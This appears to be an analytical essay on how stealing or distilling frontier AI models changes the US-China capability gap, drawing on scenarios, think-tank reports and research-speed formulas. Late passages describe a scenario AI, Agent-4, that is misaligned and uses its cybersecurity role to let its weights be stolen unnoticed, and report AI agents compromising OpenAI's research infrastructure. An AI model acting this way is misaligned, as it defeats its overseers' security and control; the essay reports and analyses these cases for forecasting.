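A thief with the weights can see the probability the model gives every possible next token, not just the tokens in its answers, and can train a new model on those probabilities. Cursor used this kind of training to make its own model, Composer 2, faster. It added layers that predict several tokens ahead and trained them to match the main model's exact probabilities.

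A thief can also use the stolen weights as the starting point for other models. *Small LLMs* (2026) cites research in which small models trained better when they began with weights selected from a large one. A rival that has only the model's answers must supply its own base model, and the result depends on that base. In the table above, the smallest Qwen model learned from the same teacher as the largest but scored less than half as high on AIME.

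A company that sells access to its model can limit how much a customer can use it, close suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning. Epoch AI notes that it can also keep its most powerful models for itself or for selected customers. A thief with the weights faces none of these restrictions and can generate as much training data as its chips allow.

Most importantly, only someone who has the weights can change them. A thief can continue pretraining the full-sized model or apply reinforcement learning to it. This can take the thief beyond what the leader built, whereas a rival that copies the model's answers is mostly rebuilding abilities the leader already has.

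### Post-training against a new base

A stolen model remains useful for longer if most of the leader's progress comes from post-training, because the thief can do the same kind of work on the same base. If the progress comes from new and larger pretraining runs, the leader will soon replace the base that the thief is working on.

This can be put in terms of the thief's pace, f. Let p be the share of the leader's progress that comes from post-training an existing base, and let q be how fast the thief does that work compared with the leader. If the thief can't pretrain a better base of its own, then

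f = p × q.

Suppose the leader needs to regain six months and q is 0.8. If post-training accounts for 30% of progress, f is 0.24 and the leader needs about eight months. If post-training accounts for 80%, f is 0.64 and the leader needs almost 17 months. The formula treats progress from post-training and progress from better base models as separate, although a better base model also makes post-training more productive. It also gives only an average, because a new base model arrives all at once.

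The share has probably varied a lot. When Epoch AI estimated the compute behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, it assumed that OpenAI had built o1 on the existing model GPT-4o. If that is correct, a thief with GPT-4o's weights would already have had the base for the next big advance and lacked only the method. Epoch AI thinks the step to reasoning improved efficiency much more than most other innovations did. If gw is right that OpenAI's pretraining stalled for two years, a base stolen early in the stall would have stayed valuable for an unusually long time, until the new base of March 2026 made it obsolete.

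A larger base doesn't automatically have this effect. *EvoLM* (2025) tested models of half a billion to four billion parameters and found that the benefits of pretraining levelled off at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. Larger models did clearly better after post-training only once they had reached that point. A four-billion-parameter model pretrained on 80 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, did worse after post-training than a model a quarter of its size. If a leader rushed out a bigger model after a theft, without enough data or time to train it properly, the thief's well-trained older base could still be competitive.

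## What copying from frontier models has done to the gap so far

Developers have copied each other's models for at least two years without stealing them. Some train published weights further, and others train their own models on a rival's answers. Either way, a follower gets some of the leader's capabilities without the leader's chips or staff, as a thief would. These followers' later progress is the closest thing to a test of whether a closed gap reopens.

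### Building on published weights

A company that starts from another developer's open weights is in much the same technical position as one that stole the weights. Cursor's technical report confirms that the company built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5.

Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026 and took first place on a prominent coding leaderboard. That is at best an indirect comparison with Composer 2, but a borrowed base model clearly becomes outdated quickly. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. Unlike a thief, Cursor can start again from the new model if it accepts the licence, because Moonshot published K3's weights too.

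The Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers all scored below R1, so Alibaba's weights gave DeepSeek smaller products but didn't help it catch up with anyone. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had a stronger model to learn from, OpenAI's o1. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), another Reuters report, describes how they selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages for training a Qwen model. The researchers warned that relying too much on this method could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

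A developer can also improve an old base model while it waits for a new one. In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI, also called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.4, which reuses a 750-billion-parameter model. Z.AI claims that design changes make GLM-5.4 as good as models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, a thief that can devise its own improvements could keep a stolen base competitive for some time. But Z.AI still plans to replace GLM-5.4 with GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters.

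These examples are weak evidence about a race because none of the companies was trying to beat the original developer at everything, which a state that stole a frontier model might try to do.

### How much the distillation campaigns took

The distillation campaigns are closer to a race, because the accused companies compete directly with the developers they allegedly copied. Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the US think tank SCSP. The report also counts about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP stresses that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

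The amount of training data the companies obtained depends on the length of the exchanges as well as their number. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by CNAS, another US think tank, cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that 16 million of the exchanges produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,000 to 25,000 tokens each. The last column of the table applies those rates to each company, assuming their exchanges were of similar length.

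| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 270–720 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 120–325 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion |

Even Alibaba's upper figure is only about 5% of the 15 trillion tokens that Moonshot used to continue training Kimi K2. But these amounts are large for post-training, since about four billion tokens were enough for DeepSeek's experiments with R1 and Qwen. The copied answers could therefore have taught the Chinese models a lot about reasoning and programming but supplied little of their basic training.

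CNAS compares the tokens with the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. It concludes that even if the companies divided the total among them, each share would be larger than R1's data set "by orders of magnitude." Under Lambert's estimate, an equal split would give each of the three companies about eight to 21 times as much as that data set. But the split was very unequal, and DeepSeek's share of the detected traffic was smaller than R1's data set. DeepSeek may have taken more from other American models or without being detected.

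Later reports give higher totals. In September 2026, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory issued that month by the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation "the critical core" of how the six accused companies develop models.

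The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 the month after Anthropic released Fable 5, so the data probably affected only the last stages of training. If the claim is right, a follower can use data from a leader's newest model to train its own within weeks of the leader's release.

Some of the agencies' details can't be right. They list GPT-5 among the models from which DeepSeek took data to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out early in 2025, months before GPT-5, so GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions. This mistake is a reason not to rely on the agencies' account of which data went into which model, though it doesn't disprove that the campaigns took place.

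### What the copied data contributed

CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would hardly put so much effort into distillation if it didn't work. During its distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. CNAS adds that Chinese developers probably get some expert-written data and reinforcement-learning environments from American models, because China has few firms that supply them. Copying answers also saves Chinese developers computing power, because American chips produce the answers.

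This is good evidence that distillation helps, but it doesn't measure how much. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Analysts don't have the data or the base models to do this.

Test scores can't show how distillation has affected the gap either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this pattern, since scientific and programming skills may be easier to extract. But CNAS points out that companies with limited resources might also concentrate on commercially useful skills, which could produce the same pattern.

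Sources disagree about how much copying has narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as much as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP also credits Chinese engineers with real advances and warns that a narrowing gap doesn't prove that copying caused it.

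In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party take a stronger position, concluding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees investigated for seven months and received classified briefings, so they may know more than outside analysts. But their report is also a case for Congress and the administration to penalise extraction and support an American alternative to Chinese open models.

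A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere. In July it had said that many American companies also distil Chinese models, according to DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制*. Chinese officials privately told their American counterparts that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

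Some Chinese critics of the accusations still think distillation matters. Huxiu's commentary *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026) accuses Anthropic of using the phrase "distillation attack" to lump together breach of contract, fake accounts and the forwarding of users' data. But it also argues that a complete ban on distillation would deny Chinese companies a way to catch up. It adds that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has banned the practice internally. If that is true, comparing ByteDance's progress with that of its Chinese rivals would help show how much distillation matters, although the companies differ in many other ways.

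### How the measured gap has moved

The American lead has shrunk and then grown again while the copying went on. SCSP estimates the lead from a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. The best American model scored about 142 in January 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 163 in June 2026, a gain of about 1.2 points a month. Dividing the later gaps by that rate gives a rough estimate of the lead in months.

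| Date | American lead | Equivalent in time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 points | not comparable |
| January 2025, after DeepSeek-R1 | 3 points | 2.4 months |
| November 2025 | 9 points | 7.3 months |
| July 2026, after Kimi K3 | 5 points | 4 months |

R1 nearly closed the gap, but ten months later the gap was three times as wide. The lead had grown by almost five months in ten, which makes f about 0.5 in the formula for the thief's pace. But from January 2025 to July 2026 the lead grew by only 1.6 months in 18, which makes f about 0.9. The longer period is the better guide because it starts and ends just after a strong Chinese release, when the gap is narrowest. If the gaps at the start and end of that period were each off by one point, f could be anywhere between about 0.8 and 1.

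Followers that copy continually have nearly kept pace with the American frontier, but they have not caught up, and any near-tie has been temporary.

A percentage difference in index scores is a poor measure of how far behind a follower is, because it depends on where the scale starts. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had fallen to about 3%, the lowest on record. Kimi K3's score of 158 on the Epoch index is also about 3% below 163, but that difference represents four months of progress.

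Chinese developers' own estimates vary too. DeepSeek estimated in its V4 paper that the model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put China's AI industry six to 18 months behind, as Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*. Liang blamed a shortage of computing power, not of talent.

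Tests of hacking ability show a narrower gap than in 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of six to ten months. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

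AISI also tested the models on longer simulated attacks. One required 32 steps on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On this attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. Still, we would expect a larger lag on long attacks if short tests overstate what followers can do, perhaps because followers' training concentrated on the skills those tests measure.

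AISI warned that its results couldn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. By September an open model apparently had, according to an American developer's finding cited by the House committees. The developer found that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees conclude that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But Mythos Preview was then five months old, so the example suggests the usual lag has persisted, even through an unusually large advance.

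### After the crackdown on distillation

If copying has held the gap down, the gap should grow when the copying stops. American companies began to make distillation harder in 2026, which provides an early and imperfect test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had started sharing information about distillation by April, according to a Fudan University account that cites Bloomberg. From September, OpenAI and Anthropic went further by giving suspicious users worse answers or switching them to weaker models, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information and Reuters.

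These measures did not stop the copying at first. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that by late October DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on its answers for new models. RYT9's *ศึก AI สหรัฐฯ-จีนระอุ*, a Thai summary of the story, identifies these as Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek released its upgrade on 17 October, so it took about six weeks to use a new American model to improve its own.

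A month later the measures seemed to be having some effect. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work as well. Moonshot responded by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. A leader that protects only its own model may therefore gain little if rivals can distill another company's model that is almost as good.

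The US government tightened chip controls at the same time, which makes the effect of the safeguards harder to isolate. Since 19 November, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. This rule was only days old when Reuters reported the delay to GLM-5.5, so it can't explain much of that delay. It could have a larger effect on Moonshot, which relied on Nvidia chips abroad to develop Kimi K3.

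If Moonshot lost all its foreign computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. If each major model is four months behind the frontier at release, lengthening the interval from six months to 12 would increase Moonshot's lag just before the next release from ten months to 16. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce both lags.

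In late November, the headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) included a more general forecast that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months. The figure probably comes from researchers at DeepSeek. KIberblick, citing The Information, reports that they estimated in October that the Chinese lag of three to six months could grow to nine if American companies blocked distillation completely. If so, the figure is a conditional estimate from one Chinese company, not a measurement of the crackdown's effect.

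The estimate fits well with the earlier figures on chips. If distillation shortens the lag by three to six months, and effective compute grows 14-fold a year, then distillation is equivalent to having about two to four times as much compute. That agrees with Epoch AI's guess that distillation gives a severalfold saving in compute. A lag of nine months without distillation is also close to the ten and a half months that the chip formula gives for a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute. These estimates all rest on rough assumptions, but they suggest that copying offsets part of an advantage in chips, and that this part returns when the copying stops.

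### From repeated copying to a single theft

Even with distillation, the best Chinese models are still a few months behind, whereas a thief who took the leader's newest model would start with no gap. But a company that distils can learn from each new American model within weeks, without a break-in. Chinese developers have therefore probably improved faster since 2025 than a thief could without any further copying.

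After stealing the weights, a real thief would have no reason to stop distilling the leader's later models. Under the DeepSeek researchers' estimate, a Chinese thief that did both would eventually fall three to six months behind, as Chinese developers are now. If American companies blocked distillation, the lead would grow to about nine months. Reaching that lead would take at least nine months if the thief started level with the leader. Protecting later models' answers could therefore affect how much of its lead the leader regains, even after it has failed to protect the weights.

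The value of copying also depends on how fast the leader moves. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. They ask how the gap would change if American developers slowed down to work on safety. A rival that depends on distillation would have fewer new models to copy, so it should slow down too, but only after it had learned what it could from existing ones. A thief with the full weights would depend less on new American releases, because it could keep training the stolen model.

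The leader could also speed up. CFR suggests that the gap may already have been widening in the spring of 2026, because American companies were using AI to develop their next models faster. Distillation gives a follower some of those models' skills, but the companies can keep their strongest research systems to themselves unless someone steals them.

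## What changes when the stolen model can do AI research

A thief who steals a model that can do AI research gets a better model and a faster way to make new ones, which is why Aschenbrenner worries much more about losing an automated researcher than about losing a model like GPT-4. But the leader still has the model too, and usually has more chips to run it on.

### The research multiplier

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), uses a research multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. A developer has a multiplier of 1.5 if it makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so it is usually lower than the speed-up in a single task such as writing code.

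The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which the forecasters think account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding compute, which AI researchers can't do quickly. So total progress speeds up by roughly the average of the multiplier and 1. With a multiplier of 10, a developer progresses about 5.5 times as fast as it would without AI.

Stealing any model closes the gap, but a model that can do AI research can raise the thief's pace, f, much more than an ordinary one. Suppose two developers have equal chips and staff, and the leader's model gives it a multiplier of 3 on algorithmic progress. Without that model, the rival progresses at a third of the leader's pace. With a stolen copy, it matches the leader's pace, and the leader never regains its lead.

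### The same AI researcher on fewer chips

In Banerjee's example, the thief gets the leader's whole research speed-up. But a thief with fewer chips than the leader would run fewer copies of the model and fewer experiments to test the copies' ideas.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) contains a formula that gives a rough idea of the loss. It gives equal weight to researchers' work and to compute for experiments, and assumes that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts. With Forethought's central estimates,

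pace of algorithmic progress ∝ N^0.3 × C^0.5,

where N is the number of copies doing research and C is the compute for experiments.

Suppose the leader has four times as many chips as the thief, and both divide their chips between copies and experiments in the same proportion. Running four times as many copies makes the leader's research 1.5 times as fast (4^0.3), and running four times as many experiments doubles that speed (4^0.5). The leader's algorithmic progress is therefore three times as fast as the thief's, even though both have the same AI researcher.

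The table compares this with a race between equally large teams of human researchers. Its last column covers the case where AI does nearly all the research.

| Leader's chips as a multiple of the thief's | Thief's pace if both use only human researchers | Thief's pace if both use the same AI researcher | Thief's multiplier if the leader's is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 2.4 |
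| 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 1.5 |

Without the theft, a rival with a quarter of the chips would move at a sixth of the pace of a leader with a multiplier of 3. Stealing the model would double that to a third, but the leader would still pull away.

Models that can do AI research also make chips more important. China now has far fewer chips than the United States but about as many human AI researchers. The number of automated researchers a country can run depends on its chips, so a thief with a quarter of the leader's chips also has a quarter of its automated researchers. It then matters much less how well researchers can replace experiments, a question Whitfill and Wu's data couldn't settle.

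The exponents are very uncertain. Forethought's full model applies diminishing returns to experiments as well, which would raise the pace of a thief with a quarter of the chips from 0.33 to 0.44. The table also covers only the period when both sides have the same model. Once the leader builds a better AI researcher, the thief has fewer and worse researchers than the leader.

### Stealing now or waiting

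*AI 2027* follows a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. It is a forecast, not evidence, but it draws on past trends, expert feedback and about 25 tabletop exercises. Its forecasters say their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026.

In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-1 makes the company's AI research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, and China could speed up its own research by nearly 50% by stealing the model's weights. By the middle of the year, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its leading AI company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal a model, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. China's leaders must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that they may no longer be able to steal.

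The scenario's speed-up figures suggest why a thief might prefer to wait for a better model. Agent-1 would make China's research up to 50% faster, while its successor, Agent-2, triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, a 200% increase. If a thief has only one attempt and would certainly succeed now, waiting for Agent-2 gives a larger expected speed-up as long as the later attempt has more than a one-in-four chance of succeeding. This calculation ignores the thief's shortage of chips for running either model and the months of help from Agent-1 that the thief gives up by waiting.

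A late theft also leaves the leader less time to recover. The gap starts to grow again as soon as the thief has the weights, so a thief that wants to be level with the leader at a particular moment would do best to steal shortly before it. But a thief that waits falls further behind in the meantime. Dean (2025) argues in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, that a lead in AI-assisted research can compound. Dean also expects that a government-backed effort to secure the weights against the most capable states would take about 12 months, even if the company could already resist criminal gangs. A leader that starts this work only after a theft could therefore have its next model stolen too.

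In the scenario, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2. The attackers copy the weights in fragments from about 25 servers in less than two hours. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails. Its spies obtain algorithmic secrets, but these are of little use because Russia has no notable AI project.

By August in the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent is improving its copy of Agent-2, but at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". China has 10% of the world's compute and OpenBrain has 20%. Forethought's formula gives a similar result for a twofold difference in chips, with the follower moving at 0.57 times the leader's pace. In the scenario, China is two months behind, with an AI research multiplier of 10 compared with 25 for the United States.

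After six months at half the leader's pace, China should have been at least three months behind. The actual gap was smaller, possibly because a Chinese agent inside OpenBrain was still passing on algorithmic secrets until August, including the design of Agent-3, the successor to the stolen model.

OpenBrain has regained a lead of only two months, a third of its old one, but it is much further ahead in algorithms than before the theft. Its multiplier rose from 10 in June to 25 in August, so the two-month lead represents between 20 and 50 months of progress at the pace of unassisted human researchers. The old six-month lead, at a multiplier of 1.5, represented nine months of progress at that pace.

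### A second theft

A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), keeps the same timeline but has three American companies close together in the lead. China still steals Agent-2 in early 2027. In October it also steals Agent-4, OpenBrain's first superhuman AI researcher. Agent-4 has aims that OpenBrain did not intend, and it uses its role in the company's cybersecurity to let the theft succeed unnoticed.

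The US government then finds that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. DeepCent stops using its copy soon after, but by then its main model has learned enough from Agent-4 to be nearly as capable. China is ahead in early November. The US president uses emergency powers under the Defense Production Act to transfer most of OpenBrain's compute to a rival American company, Elaris Labs, and by December the United States "has narrowly recouped its lead".

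| | *AI 2027* | The 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US companies | One, three to nine months ahead of the others | Three, about a month apart |
| Models China steals | Agent-2 | Agent-2 and Agent-4 |
| What the US does with its best model | Keeps using it | Shuts it down |
| US compute | Divided among companies | Mostly in one company from November 2027 |
| Position of China | Two months behind in August 2027 | Ahead in early November, narrowly behind in December |

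The second theft alone would only have brought China level with the United States, because OpenBrain had the same model. China moved ahead because the United States stopped using Agent-4 after DeepCent had already learned from it. The American recovery then depended on chips the government could move between companies.

*AI 2027* estimates that the same emergency measure would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, while China has 10%. By Forethought's formula, this would cut the thief's pace from 0.57 to 0.28 times the leader's. A government that can quickly pool its country's chips may therefore be able to recover from a theft that a single company could not.

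OpenAI lost some access to its own best model in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on Astra, its newest model, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and work on other models made up about 85% of the difference. So a leader that restricts its best model can keep its chips in use, but it loses some of that model's help with research.

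The second scenario is as speculative as the first. Kokotajlo said its events seemed a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. The scenario also assumes that the US government reacts somewhat more competently than in *AI 2027*. If the government had hesitated over pooling the chips, China could have stayed ahead longer.

### How much progress could fit into a year

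Both scenarios assume that progress becomes much faster once AI systems do the research. Forethought tries to estimate how much faster it could become through better software alone, without more compute. Its model starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought estimates that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median estimate of 8 times.

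After that first jump, progress could speed up or slow down. Better software provides more and better AI researchers, but further improvements become harder to find. Forethought represents the balance between these effects by r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort. The time needed for each doubling of software is the time needed for the previous one multiplied by

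2^(p(1/r − 1)),

where p reflects how much faster research goes when more researchers work in parallel. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If it is below 1, each takes longer.

Forethought's central estimates are 1.2 for r and 0.3 for p. Software has recently doubled about every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would cut the first doubling to about 11 days. The next doubling would take only about 3% less time, so most of the acceleration would come from the initial speed-up, and a thief with the model would get some of that immediately. If r were 3.6, the top of Forethought's range, each doubling would take about 14% less time than the one before, and a leader that was slightly ahead would pull away quickly.

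Forethought ran the model many times with different values and estimated a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. It calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers. Progress could be faster than the model predicts, since compute would probably keep growing. It could also be slower, because the model leaves out any pauses for safety tests or legal checks.

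Training time is another possible obstacle. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that training each new generation of AI could take months, but argues that better algorithms could shorten the runs. A thief avoids this delay for the stolen model, which is already trained, but faces it when training a successor.

### What a short lead is worth

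When progress is this fast, a lead of a few months can mean a very large gap in capability. Forethought assumes that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. The table shows how much more effective compute the leader's best model has than the follower's at different rates of progress.

| Rate of progress | Two-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Recent rate | 1.5 times | 3 times |
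| Three years of progress in one year | 3 times | 32 times |
| Ten years of progress in one year | 46 times | 100,000 times |

At the fastest rate, a two-month lead gives as large an advantage in capability as a 20-month lead does at the recent rate. A thief that expects to trail by only two months could therefore be in a very weak position. But the leader could still pause for at most two months, so Aschenbrenner's concern about short leads remains.

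But software can't improve for ever. Forethought guesses that the improvements remaining when AI takes over the research would equal six to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. As the leader nears that limit, it slows down and a follower can catch up. If the leader reaches the limit after 12 months and the thief moves at half its pace, the thief's software is furthest behind at 12 months and catches up at 24.

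The leader would still have more chips. Once software stops improving, only compute separates the two, so the formula for converting extra chips into months of lead uses only the growth rate of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a leader with twice the follower's compute is just over five months ahead, compared with about three months when algorithms are also improving. The follower therefore catches up fully only if it also has as many chips.

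In an online discussion, two forecasters argued about whether catching up at that stage would come too late. One imagined that Israel had 5% of the world's compute and was six months ahead of the United States, which had more than ten times as much. The forecaster conceded that the United States would probably catch up "pretty fast" with so many more chips. But if it didn't, and technology were advancing 100 times as fast as normal, six months would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress. Israel might already be building robots and factories that no other country could match, and its rivals would gain little from catching up in AI.

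The other forecaster replied that rebuilding the physical economy could take years even with superhuman AI, giving followers time to catch up. Some companies would also be hard to replace. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing the most advanced chips, could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and work with the follower. The two forecasters agreed that the outcome depended on how far software could improve, how fast factories could multiply, and whether the leader sabotaged its rivals.

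The concession about compute also applies to theft, though neither forecaster was discussing it. A thief usually has fewer chips than the developer it steals from, so it couldn't count on catching up in the same way if it fell behind. A leader that loses its lead to a thief, as the United States does in the 2026 scenario, is much better placed to recover.

### How much AI speeds up research today

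AI already speeds up research inside the leading companies. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note that METR attributed "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration to AI, which implies that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

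If algorithms account for half of progress, as that scenario assumes, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires a research multiplier of about 2.4. That is between the multiplier of 2 that OpenBrain gets from the latest version of Agent-1 in January 2027 and the 3 it gets from Agent-2. A thief with enough chips might therefore already gain almost as much from stealing Anthropic's best research model as China gains in the scenario.

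Other evidence also points to a substantial speed-up, although it mostly concerns programming:

- Early in 2026, engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic worked about 1.4 times as fast with AI as without it, and the figure then rose to about 1.6, according to Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*.
- Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days produced more than an engineer could do unaided in 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. This is an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would build different things.
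- By August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work.

AI still can't replace the researchers. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.1 remained "well below" the capability of the company's researchers and engineers. METR (2026) tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, and found it substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

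AI models still have weak judgement. Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At OpenAI, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The thief would need experienced researchers to get the most from a stolen model, and the leader would still have its own researchers.

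The thief would also have to work out how best to use the model. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks rivals could learn something valuable from how it uses AI in research, and stealing the weights probably wouldn't give the thief most of that knowledge.

This may not protect the leader's position for long. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using AI. Before METR's report, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

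### Whether AI research favours the side with more chips

Using AI for research takes a lot of compute. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI agents would cost a customer more than $600, and the heaviest users' would cost more than $7,000. A thief with few chips couldn't give its staff as much help, even with the same model. OpenAI also says compute limits its progress and may limit it more as other bottlenecks disappear. Its researchers now run more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's compute has also grown, so AI may not be the main reason.

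Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's figures on code to estimate how much AI increases researchers' output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, their total output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 to allow for AI helping more with less important code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions, and the figure could be below 2 if AI writes much longer code for the same job.

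To estimate the effect on all research and development, Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt:

overall speed-up = (researchers' speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45.

When researchers get 2.5 times as much done, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 1.66, close to the 1.7 derived from METR's report. Tripling compute speeds it up by almost as much, a factor of 1.64. A thief with a third of the leader's compute would therefore lose about as much from having fewer chips as it gained from the stolen AI researcher, even if it could run as many copies as the leader.

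Estimates differ widely on how much faster researchers must work to double the overall pace of progress. Greenblatt's formula gives about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses five times, and puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around eight. Anthropic's own estimate in the spring implied about 40, which Redwood Research considers far too high. The more extra labour it takes to double the pace, the less useful a stolen AI researcher is to a thief without many chips.

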